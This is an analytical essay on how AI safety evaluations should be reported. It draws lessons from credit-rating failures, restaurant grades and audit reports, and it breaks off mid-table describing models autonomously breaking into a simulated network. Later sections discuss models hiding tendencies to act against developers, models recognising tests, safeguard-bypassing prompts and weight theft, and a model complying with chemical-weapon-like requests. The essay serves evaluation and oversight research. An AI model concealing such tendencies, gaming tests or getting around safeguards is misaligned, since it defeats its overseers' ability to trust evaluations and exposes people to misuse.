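Suppose 20 percent of new models are dangerous, and an honest evaluator clears every safe model but misses one dangerous model in ten. Out of 100 models, the evaluator clears 80 safe ones and 2 dangerous ones, so a model with a favourable summary has about a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that 30 percent of evaluators clear everything to keep their clients happy, and that their favourable summaries read the same as honest ones. Evaluators then clear an average of 7.4 dangerous models out of 100, and the chance that a model with a favourable summary is dangerous rises to about 8.5 percent.

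If evaluators published their evidence, critics could expose some of the lenient ones. Under layered disclosure, the public has to rely on another reader with private access to do this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and that independent watchdogs could report how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The public could then judge the auditing system without seeing individual reports.

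Those figures might take years to mean much, because soft and honest evaluators give the same answer about a safe model. If an overseer repeated 20 randomly chosen audits, only about four would involve dangerous models. Even if the original evaluators had caught all four and the second auditors made no mistakes, nearly half of evaluators could still be soft (at 95 percent confidence). An overseer would learn more by also reading the working papers, which may show signs of a softened conclusion, such as a worrying result left out of the summary.

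## What credit ratings show about coarse grades

Credit rating agencies have published letter grades for more than a century, so they have a much longer record than any AI evaluator. A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA, AA, A and BBB down through several lower grades to D, for default, and investors call anything rated BBB or better "investment grade". In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, thousands of securities with the top grade turned out to be far riskier than their grades indicated. The coarseness of the scale may have contributed, but several other things went wrong at the same time, and most of them could have gone wrong on a finer scale too.

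### From railroad bonds to banking rules

In 1909 John Moody published a book that sorted most of America's listed railroad bonds into letter grades. No law referred to the grades, and a careful reader could have worked out most of them from public information. *The Value of Ratings*, a 2025 study, finds that the grades still affected the market. When Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, investors began to demand a higher yield. Rated bonds also became cheaper to trade, because the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. So a coarse grade can inform people even without official force.

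For about sixty years, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Around 1970 the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies and governments whose bonds they rated. Historians usually attribute the change to the photocopier, which made it easy to share a manual without paying, and to the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad, which made issuers keen to reassure lenders.

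Regulators wrote the letter grades into law. In 1936 they barred American banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to use ratings from approved agencies in its capital rules for brokers. From 2002, a US bank with $100 of AAA or AA mortgage securities needed $1.60 of its own capital to cover possible losses, compared with $4 for A, $8 for BBB and $16 for BB.

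### How subprime mortgages became AAA securities

Subprime mortgages are loans to home buyers with weak credit records. Banks pooled thousands of them and sold the right to the repayments in slices called tranches. The junior tranches took the first losses, so the senior tranche could be much safer than the average loan.

Suppose a pool contains 100 equal mortgages, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and that each default loses half of the loan. The junior tranches absorb losses of up to 20 percent of the pool, so the senior tranche loses money only if more than 40 borrowers default. If borrowers default independently, the chance of that is far below one in a billion. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a nationwide housing slump. Half the borrowers would default in a slump, and about 7.9 percent would default otherwise. The average default rate is still 10 percent, but the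 senior tranche now loses money almost 5 percent of the time. Its safety depends mainly on how likely the borrowers are to default together, which an analyst can't learn by studying the loans one at a time.

The junior tranches were harder to sell. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO) created new demand for them. These CDOs pooled junior tranches from many deals and divided the repayments into tranches again, and the agencies rated most of the resulting debt AAA. This made it even more important to know whether defaults would happen at the same time, because a slump bad enough to wipe out one junior tranche would probably wipe out many others.

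At the commission's *Press Event on the Release of the Final Report* (2011), its chairman, Phil Angelides, said that Moody's had rated 45,000 mortgage securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Only six American companies had that rating in early 2010. At an earlier hearing, Angelides said in his *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* (2010) that Moody's had given 9,029 mortgage securities an AAA rating in 2006 alone, or more than 30 every working day. These securities were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of them.

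*The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, the small steps within and between letter grades. A drop that large would take a AAA security below investment grade. Downgrades did not always lead to large losses, however. Many AAA securities backed directly by mortgages eventually paid most of what they owed, while many CDOs built from junior tranches lost nearly everything.

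### Bad models and generous adjustments

The agencies said they had made an honest mistake, as had almost everyone else. Their models did give too little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. But Angelides pointed out that prices had risen 89 percent between 2000 and 2006, and that a 2006 report from a different part of Moody's had warned of an overheated market. House prices had fallen only about 4 percent from their peak when Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007, which suggests the ratings left very little margin for error.

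Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the commission that the failure was confined to securities related to housing. Truthout challenged this by pointing to CDOs made from securities issued by banks, insurers and property trusts. Moody's rated at least 103 of these, worth $55 billion, and many became virtually worthless. The housing slump also hurt banks and property companies, so this only partly rebuts his claim. But it suggests that the agency had trouble with pooled risks in general, not only with forecasting house prices.

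One leading agency often departed from its own model, so bad models can't be the whole explanation. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the share of each of 916 CDOs that the agency's model allowed to be AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. In a 2009 draft, they reported that 84 percent of the agency's adjustments to the model's result were upward. On average, the adjustments raised the AAA share of a deal by 12.1 percentage points.

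The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, those tranches averaged 42.6 percent of the deal, and the agency raised that to 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, the average was about 85 percent, and the agency made almost no adjustment. Griffin and Tang looked for legitimate reasons, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, but these didn't explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

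The agency also failed to apply its own definition of AAA. Of the AAA tranches issued between January 1997 and March 2007, only 1.4 percent met its published AAA limit on the chance of default, and most of the rest met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had applied the AAA limit and made no adjustments, these tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and investors would have paid about $86 billion less for the 916 deals.

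The researchers also built a simple simulation, and its results were fairly close to those of the agency's model. But the simulation used the agency's assumptions about the quality of the loans and how far defaults would move together, so the match doesn't show that those assumptions were right. The model was probably too optimistic already, and the agency's manual adjustments made the ratings more so. Investors who saw only "AAA" couldn't tell how much of the grade came from the model and how much from the adjustments.

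### Payment, shopping and competition

The agencies had an obvious reason to be generous because issuers paid them. Angelides noted that Moody's revenue from rating complex products grew by 523 percent between 1998 and 2007. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the commission that his team "could not turn a deal down" (ThinkAdvisor, 2010). Managers' performance reviews depended on their market share. A bank that disliked one agency's proposed rating could also take the deal to another, a practice known as ratings shopping.

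But issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without such a disaster. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, argue that shopping became harmful only when securities became complex. Agencies give a simple bond similar ratings, so the issuer gains little by choosing among them. They disagree much more about a complex product, and if the issuer publishes only the highest rating, published ratings are too high even if every agency is unbiased.

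For example, suppose each agency's error follows a normal distribution around zero, the errors are independent, and the issuer publishes only the highest rating. The average published rating is then too high by this many notches:

| Typical error (standard deviation) | One agency | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 notches | 0 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 2 notches | 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A sophisticated investor could allow for this by marking down every published rating. But *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models a market where some investors take ratings at face value. In the model, agencies have more reason to inflate ratings when more investors do this, and during a boom, when inflation is less likely to be caught. The paper proposes making issuers pay before they learn the rating and requiring that every rating be published.

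The evidence that rating shopping caused the crisis is mixed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as we would expect if issuers shopped for ratings. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. It also found that an agency tended to adjust its ratings upward when its competitor made more lenient assumptions. Publishing every rating would do little to stop this catering, since investors would see two inflated ratings that seemed to confirm each other.

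Competition may have made credit ratings worse. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the industry when a third agency, Fitch, began to win a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched market yields less closely and predicted default less accurately.

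That finding is contested, because Fitch might have had a larger market share in industries whose ratings were high for some other reason. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for such differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels. The evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which uses data from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it.

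In Lizzeri's theory, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure because they can be vague but can't lie, so they compete by revealing more. This may not hold for rating agencies, which could compete by shading their opinions. Wang and Xu (2015) model such agencies and find that competition makes ratings worse if only the issuer can commission them, but better if agencies can also publish unsolicited ratings. If a third party pays, every agency in their model reports the truth.

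### When the law depends on a letter

Many buyers benefited from inflated ratings. A bank that bought a risky AAA-rated security could earn a higher yield than on a safer AAA bond, and it had to hold only $1.60 of capital per $100. If an agency had lowered the rating to BBB, the bank would have needed five times as much capital, and some pension funds would have had to sell. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

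Legal rules also make some boundaries matter much more than others. In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) examined why companies already rated by Moody's and S&P bought a third rating from Fitch. The third rating added little information about default, but when the first two fell on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, it could decide how regulators classed the bond.

A finer scale wouldn't have removed this pressure, because it comes from rules that favour securities on one side of a cutoff. Even if the agencies had published default probabilities to two decimal places, issuers would have had the same reason to push for a number just under the cutoff. But a coarse grade makes it harder for outsiders to notice how many securities only just qualified.

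### What Moody's finer grades revealed

On 26 April 1982, Moody's unintentionally created a good test of coarse grades when it refined its scale for the first time in 73 years. It divided most of its letter grades into three, so a bond rated A, for example, became A1, A2 or A3. Normally a rating changes because a company is doing better or worse, so researchers can't easily tell whether investors are reacting to the rating or to the news behind it. The 1982 refinement changed only the amount of published detail. Moody's gave no advance notice and changed all the bonds at once, and as Kliger and Sarig (2000) explain in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, nothing fundamental had changed at the companies that day.

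Kliger and Sarig compared each new grade with the one investors could have expected from what they already knew. When the grade was better than expected, the company's bonds rose in value and its shares fell, and the reverse happened when it was worse. The total value of the company didn't change. For example, if a company is worth $100 million and investors now value its debt at $55 million instead of $54 million, its shares must fall from $46 million to $45 million. Option prices also showed that investors expected smaller swings in the shares after good surprises and larger ones after bad surprises. Liu, Seyyed and Smith studied the same event in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (1999) and found a significant change in yields on the bonds that Moody's had marked down.

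So the broad letter grades had left out information that even professional investors hadn't worked out for themselves. Moody's moved prices even though S&P had used plus and minus signs since 1974, which makes the result more impressive. The benefit to society is less clear, since much of the effect was to shift value between shareholders and lenders.

The loss also depends heavily on how coarse the scale was to begin with. In the evenly spread market described in the case for grades, n equal grades leave an error of 1/(12n²). That is about 0.021 for two grades, 0.0023 for six and 0.0003 for eighteen. Moving from two grades to six therefore removes nine times as much error as moving from six to eighteen. By this measure, an AI evaluator that publishes only pass or fail loses far more information than Moody's did before 1982.

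That calculation assumes that quality lies on a single scale and that the certifier measures it correctly, and neither was true of the AAA mortgage securities. Wojtowicz shows in *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* that investors should have demanded much higher yields on CDO tranches than on corporate bonds with similar ratings. Two securities can have the same chance of default even though one defaults at random and the other defaults mostly in a slump, when its owner most needs the money. An eighteen-grade scale based on the chance of default would still give both the same grade.

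Publishing the reasons for each rating would probably have helped more than publishing finer grades. Griffin and Tang found the adjustments by comparing the agency's model with its final ratings, and a sceptical investor with the same data could have done that before buying. But reports explaining the ratings weren't compulsory, and many CDOs had none. The banks that designed the deals could use the agencies' software free of charge, so the sellers often knew more about the ratings than the buyers did. More disclosure wouldn't have helped buyers who wanted only the letter, and the capital rules meant that many did.

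### The record on ordinary companies

Letter grades have worked much better for ordinary corporate bonds than for mortgage securities. In Moody's records for 1970 to 2010, roughly half a percent of companies with the top rating defaulted within ten years, compared with about 5 percent of those rated Baa (Moody's equivalent of BBB) and more than 40 percent of those rated B. The agencies ranked companies well using the same letters they later used for mortgage securities and, after about 1970, the same method of payment.

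This is good evidence that neither coarse grades nor issuer payment always leads to disaster. Ordinary companies publish accounts, and enough of them default each year for an agency to discover its mistakes. They also default for many different reasons, so one bad assumption is less likely to ruin thousands of ratings at once. And most companies issue bonds only occasionally, whereas a few investment banks regularly brought the agencies mortgage deals and could take a lot of business elsewhere.

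This record is limited evidence, because an agency can rank companies correctly and still understate the risk for all of them. It may also react too slowly when a company gets into trouble. For example, Enron had an investment-grade rating until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

### Reforms since 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, and created an office at the SEC that examines the rating agencies every year. Rating agencies still issue letter grades, but since 2015 they have also had to publish a form with each rating that explains the main assumptions, the limits of the data and how much the rating might change if the assumptions were wrong.

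Issuers still pay for their own ratings. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the act had done little to change this, even though Senate investigators had found that Moody's and S&P failed to act on their own internal warnings about the mortgage market. Congress asked the SEC to consider having a public body assign agencies to deals, but the SEC never adopted the idea. It did require issuers of complex securities to share their data with rival agencies, which could then publish unsolicited ratings, but few agencies have done so. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still account for more than 90 percent of outstanding ratings, according to the SEC.

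Attempts to punish bad ratings have had mixed results. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. Dodd-Frank made agencies liable as experts if an issuer printed their ratings in a prospectus. The agencies refused to let issuers print them, which threatened to halt sales of new asset-backed securities. Within days, the SEC waived its requirement that the ratings be printed.

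Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found in 2015 that corporate bond ratings had become lower but not more accurate after the act. The agencies gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. An agency that fears a lawsuit can protect itself by lowering all its ratings, which is easier than making them more accurate. The study of government bond ratings is more encouraging. It found that regulatory pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win market share.

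Removing ratings from official rules has also been difficult, because a replacement has to be nearly as quick and cheap to use. During the 2020 emergency, the Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which companies' bonds it could buy.

### Counterparts in AI evaluation

AI evaluators face the modelling problem in a worse form than the agencies did. A rating agency can check its judgements of ordinary companies against decades of defaults, but AI evaluators have no record of catastrophes to check a "low risk" verdict against. Different evaluators could also make the same mistakes at once, as the agencies did with mortgages. If several use the same weak elicitation method, they may all miss the same dangerous ability in every model they test. The problem is less severe for capability tests, since people who use a model after its release often discover what it can do, but a model's hidden tendency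 to act against its developer might not show up until much later.

AI evaluators also make adjustments by hand, much as the rating agencies did. They must decide whether to count a shortcut as a success and how far to trust a test the model may have recognised, and they have less of a standard method to fall back on than the agencies did. Banning such judgements would be unwise, but an evaluator can publish the result both with and without them, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders could then check whether the adjustments tend to favour developers, without needing 916 cases. If an evaluator were equally likely to adjust in either direction, at least ten out of twelve adjustments would favour the developer only about one time in fifty.

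AI evaluators currently have a weaker financial conflict than the rating agencies. METR works unpaid, and no evaluator issues 30 favourable verdicts a day. But evaluators need access, so a developer's choice of evaluator can create some of the same pressure as a fee. The compulsory audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 will also bring AI closer to a system in which developers pay their auditors, as issuers pay rating agencies. Wang and Xu's model suggests having a third party pay the auditor and letting other evaluators test the models without an invitation. Uninvited testing is already possible for models sold to the public, but not for unreleased models or internal records.

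Legal thresholds have the weakest counterpart in AI evaluation so far. Neither California nor New York makes a model's release depend on an outside evaluator's grade. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels do trigger safeguards, but the company set those levels and can change them. If a legislature tied legal requirements to an outside grade, evaluators would face pressure over models near the cutoff, whether they published letters or numbers. Lawmakers could make each cutoff matter less by increasing the required safeguards in small steps, but evaluators would then have to measure risk precisely enough to tell the steps apart.

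## Which format helps decision-makers most

Most readers of an AI evaluation have their own decisions to make, and a cutoff that suits one reader can mislead another. A legal cutoff, by contrast, is the same for everyone who applies it.

### Readers with different thresholds

Suppose the risk from different models is spread uniformly between 0 and 100, and an evaluator fails every model above 50. A small software firm should take extra precautions only if the risk is above 70. If it takes them for every model that fails, they will be unnecessary for the models between 50 and 70, which make up 40 percent of the fails. A hospital should take extra precautions if the risk is above 30. If it skips them for every model that passes, it will be wrong about the models between 30 and 50, which make up 40 percent of the passes. The firm and the hospital will each make the wrong decision for 20 percent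 of all models, even though the evaluator made no mistakes.

If taking a needless precaution is as bad as missing a needed one, readers whose threshold is above 75 or below 25 would do better to ignore the grade. For example, a reader with a threshold of 80 who follows the grade is wrong about 30 percent of models, but would be wrong about only 20 percent by never taking precautions.

Adding more grades reduces these errors. With lines at 25, 50 and 75, the firm and the hospital could each act on the line nearest its own threshold and be wrong about only 5 percent of models, but a reader with a threshold of 62 would still be wrong about 12 percent. A score works for any threshold, even if it is inexact. If it could be off by up to 10 points either way, with every error in that range equally likely, all three readers would be wrong about 5 percent of models.

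A grade is enough when all readers share one threshold and the evaluator sets the grade boundary there. By Blackwell's result, a score would do no harm in that case, but it wouldn't improve anyone's decision either. *The art of conversation* (Minutti-Meza, 2021) compares the traditional audit opinion to a vehicle emissions test. An official needs only a pass to let the car on the road, but some owners would also like to know how their car compares with others.

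### Restaurant grades and readers in a hurry

Blackwell's result assumes that reading takes no time or effort, but someone choosing where to have lunch won't study an inspection report. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card after each hygiene inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score. Most cities in the county soon made restaurants display the card in the window.

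*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards. Compulsory display raised hygiene scores by 5.3 percent. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and about 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

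The health finding has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The researchers found that southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the original study's data began, and that admissions were already falling from that peak when the cards were introduced. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading policies, they found the same apparent effect.

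Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with northern and central California, though not with the rest of the south. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that adding just two earlier years of data removes the effect. They also pointed out that the supposed benefit appeared across all of southern California within the first three months, before most Los Angeles restaurants had received a card. The outbreak seems a much better explanation for the fall than the cards.

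A later trial avoided this problem. When King County, which includes Seattle, introduced four hygiene ratings in 2017, researchers divided it into four regions and randomized the order in which the regions started. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, found no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or food handling, although the trial had about an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in illness. The ratings may have encouraged the public to report more suspected food poisoning. Food Safety Magazine reports that after New York City introduced letter grades in 2010, salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year compared with the rest of the state, but this comparison was not randomized.

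So there is better evidence that customers noticed the grades than that the grades made food safer. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and hygiene scores or offer evidence against them. But the Los Angeles study compared a posted grade with no posted result, so it can't show whether letters work better than numbers.

Numerical scores can also mislead readers. San Francisco restaurants post an inspection score out of 100, and Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, tested how 1,149 Californians interpreted these scores. Nearly all restaurants score above 70, and 59 percent of the inspections scored above 90. Participants greatly underestimated how many restaurants scoring between 71 and 85 had a high-risk violation, and overestimated how many scoring 96 or more had one. They also overestimated how restaurants scoring between 86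 and 90 ranked among their competitors. Perhaps they read the scores like exam marks.

Kim and Martin estimated that people with correct beliefs would have paid $2.87 less for a meal, on average, than participants did. Showing participants how the scores were distributed reduced that gap by $0.81, and adding a description of what each range meant brought the reduction to $0.87, less than a third of the gap. The description also made people overestimate the risk at the best restaurants even more. An AI evaluator who publishes "82 percent" should therefore say how other models scored and what the figure implies, but many readers will probably still misjudge it. The experiment didn't include letter grades, so people might have misread those too.

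Restaurant grades also have the advantage that most diners want the same thing from them. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie doubted that report cards would work as well for health maintenance organizations, a type of American health insurer. Some customers want the cheapest plan while others want the best care at any price, so a single rating wouldn't mean the same to all of them. AI customers probably differ at least as much in what they want.

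### When auditors had to write more

British auditing provides a large-scale test of whether longer reports help readers. From September 2013, auditors of large listed companies had to describe, alongside their standard opinion, the main risks of error in the accounts, the scope of their work and the size of error they would consider important. Their reports grew from about one page to three.

In *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) compared companies that adopted the expanded report with companies that kept the old format, over the four years around the change. They found no significant effect on audit fees, audit quality or how investors reacted when the reports came out. Reports with more detail did no better than the others. *Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies*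 found only a marginal increase in trading after smaller companies joined the scheme in 2017, although their investors had less information to begin with and so might have been expected to benefit more. That result was also highly sensitive to the method used.

Lenders may not make much use of the extra detail in expanded audit reports either. In *El impacto del informe de auditoría ampliado en la financiación bancaria*, a survey of 225 bank loan officers, only the auditor's opinion affected how useful they considered an audit, and the sections with added detail made no significant difference. Their answers may differ from how they lend.

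One likely reason for these results is that the extra pages contained little new information. Gutierrez and colleagues cite work by Lennox and co-authors, who searched companies' earlier disclosures and found that investors already knew about most of the risks. Minutti-Meza notes that auditors can satisfy the rules without revealing anything new or sensitive, and gain little by being forthcoming. KPMG's 2016 report on the contractor Carillion listed contract revenue and goodwill as matters needing attention, and alleged irregularities later emerged in both areas. But Minutti-Meza thinks the wording was unlikely to make investors look harder at the company's estimates. Carillion revealed severe financial problems in 2017 and collapsed the following year.

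Laboratory experiments are more encouraging. Minutti-Meza writes that expanded reports can inform investors and jurors in these experiments, although participants have the report in front of them and may have few other sources. New detail can also move a real market, as it did in 1982, when bond prices changed after Moody's refined its grades.

AI evaluations are more like the bond case than the audit case when they include evidence outsiders can't get elsewhere, as METR's account of Anthropic's employee survey did. A long evaluation that mostly repeats the developer's published claims would probably help readers as little as the longer audit reports did.

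### Results before and after safeguards

Omitting certain details can reverse a reader's conclusion, whatever the format. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters that block them. An evaluator can test what the model can do without these safeguards, or what a user can get from it with them in place.

Suppose model A succeeds at 80 percent of dangerous tasks without safeguards, and its safeguards block 95 percent of requests. Model B succeeds at only 10 percent, and its safeguards block half of requests. If the safeguards block easy and hard tasks equally often, users will succeed 4 percent of the time with A and 5 percent with B. A reader who sees only those two figures will think the models are about equally safe. But if someone steals A's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards, its success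 rate rises from 4 percent to 80, whereas B's would rise only from 5 percent to 10.

The results without safeguards can mislead too. A reader who sees only 80 and 10 percent might conclude that the developer can't safely sell access to A, even though A is no more useful to attackers than B as long as its safeguards hold.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, set out what follows from each combination:

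| Without safeguards | With safeguards, the model reliably refuses | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to offer online, or even to release the weights | May be safe for now, but the developer should fix the safeguards before building a stronger model |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, but the developer must protect the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

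They illustrated this with four older models, estimating the models' dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough that the models almost never refused. They tested the safeguards with 39 open-ended questions that resembled requests for help with chemical weapons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70 to 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent.

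If a regulator sets the limit on knowledge at 60 percent, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release, while OpenAI could offer o1 online and concentrate on protecting its weights. If the limit is 80 percent, both models are acceptable, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a warning for the next model. The compliance rates are rough because they come from only 39 questions, and Bowen and colleagues don't present the results as a real safety assessment. But the example shows why a reader might want two scores instead of one combined grade.

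Bowen and colleagues say evaluations should also help people prepare for stronger models and for safeguards that fail. They are answering one possible argument, that a developer needs only one convincing reason to consider a model safe, either that it lacks the dangerous ability or that the safeguards work. However, producing a version without safeguards creates another security risk because someone might steal it, so the developer has to restrict access to it.

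A 2025 review by Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they had no access to other versions. Among developers, Anthropic had concentrated on tests of a version that rarely refused, and Google on tests with safeguards. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1.

Neither kind of result sets an upper limit on the danger. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of software flaws of a certain type. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards, so readers also need the date of the test.

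Bowen and colleagues want companies, at a minimum, to announce publicly whether a model crossed a stated threshold, and to share the details with government institutes where publishing them would be dangerous. This protects sensitive information but brings back the problem of mismatched thresholds for everyone outside government. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing results against several thresholds.

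### Decisions that followed an evaluation

Lawmakers act on published results, including weak ones. Ho and colleagues report that nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after Jin and Leslie's study appeared. In 61 percent of the debates Ho's team identified, officials or commentators cited the study's finding of a 20 percent fall in illness. Other evidence may also have persuaded lawmakers, but this figure was easy to repeat, and nobody had re-examined it.

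In AI, the clearest cases of evaluations helping decision-makers are those in which developers acted on what evaluators told them privately, such as problems that government institutes found before release. Developers need this kind of detail to decide what to fix, regardless of how much is published.

Published results have influenced people more generally, as METR's chart did in the campaign to slow AI development. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluations can give different sides of a policy debate a shared reference point. A single score or chart suits this purpose much better than a hundred pages of evidence.

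It is hard to show that a published evaluation changed a particular regulator's or customer's decision. A company that rejects a model after reading an evaluation has little reason to announce it, and a regulator may have several reasons for acting. Documented cases therefore probably understate how often evaluations change decisions. Evaluators could learn more by asking readers what they decided and which part of the report they used, or by giving similar readers different formats and comparing their choices.

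### Which format suits which reader

A legislator deciding where to set a legal threshold gets little help from a grade that is already based on one. Comparable scores across several generations of models, with confidence intervals and a short account of the main doubts, are more useful. The restaurant debates suggest that legislators will repeat the headline number, so an adviser should also read the full evidence.

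For a regulator, the best format depends on how much discretion the law allows. A grade is enough if the law already sets both the risk threshold and the required safeguard. A regulator who must choose the safeguard needs scores with and without the existing protections. One who expects the developer to dispute the decision also needs the evidence behind the scores. Layered disclosure can provide this information without making dangerous details public, as long as the regulator has the staff to read it.

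Business customers who use a model online should mostly look at scores with safeguards on, from tests that resemble their own work. If they download a model and run it themselves, they also need the results without safeguards, because anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. A small business without time to review these results could rely on a grade from an insurer or trade association, if the grader sets its threshold for businesses with similar risks.

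Scientists need the full report and preferably the result for each task. Ho and colleagues could check the 20 percent figure because they had access to California's hospital records and Leslie shared notes on how the original study classified diseases. The headline figure alone couldn't have shown them the same fall in counties without grade cards. Their correction still came 16 years after the original paper. Outside scientists would have to work much faster to correct an AI evaluation while people were still using the model.

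## Whether published detail helps attackers

A scientist checking an evaluation and a criminal hoping to misuse the model may want many of the same details, and both can read a public report. But some kinds of detail would help the criminal far more than others, and evaluators can often publish something safer in place of the most dangerous details.

### Types of information hazard

Even an unpublished report can be an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, uses the term for risks from true information that might spread as well as from information that already has, and somebody might leak or steal the report. Four of Bostrom's types are relevant to AI evaluations:

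- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The mere demonstration that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it likelier that someone else will succeed in building one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which information is especially useful, even if it is already public. An attacker has countless options and saves time by learning which ones experts fear most.
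- An enemy hazard comes from information that makes an opponent stronger. It can arise through any of the other three.

Bostrom catalogued possible harms but did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of publishing. Almost any useful evaluation creates some hazard of this kind, so an evaluator also has to ask how much a passage adds to what attackers already have.

### What each kind of detail adds

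The details an evaluator might publish are listed here roughly from most to least helpful to an attacker:

| Detail | Main hazard | What an attacker gains | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that defeats a model's safeguards | Data | Access to everything the model can do | The developer may be able to block it |
| An unpatched vulnerability in real software | Data | A way into systems that run the software | It loses value as users install a fix |
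| Test questions with dangerous answers | Data | Instructions that experts have checked | Some of the answers may be in textbooks |
| Elicitation methods | Data or idea | Better results from the same model | Skilled attackers can find many of them by trial and error |
| News that a model can do something | Idea and attention | A reason to try that model | Developers often announce it themselves |

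This order is a judgement and depends on the case. A way around a weak model's safeguards is of little use to an attacker, but a vulnerability in software that every hospital uses could be disastrous. Dangerous answers would rank higher if nobody had published them before, because the chemistry they describe would still work after the developer fixed the model.

Elicitation methods vary especially widely in how much their details would help attackers. Reporting that a model does better with a larger budget would help them little. A finished harness could help them much more, as Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo shows. An evaluator can usually describe the type of harness and how much effort went into it without releasing the code.

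Published detail probably gives the most help to attackers who could follow a method but would not have discovered it. A state intelligence service could probably work out most of the detail itself, and a complete beginner might be unable to use it even with instructions.

### The Zero Energy report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to decide how much to reveal about a serious attack capability in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Earlier AISI networks had contained a weakness planted for models to find, but this one did not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models nevertheless broke in without human help. The main results also appear in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

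| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
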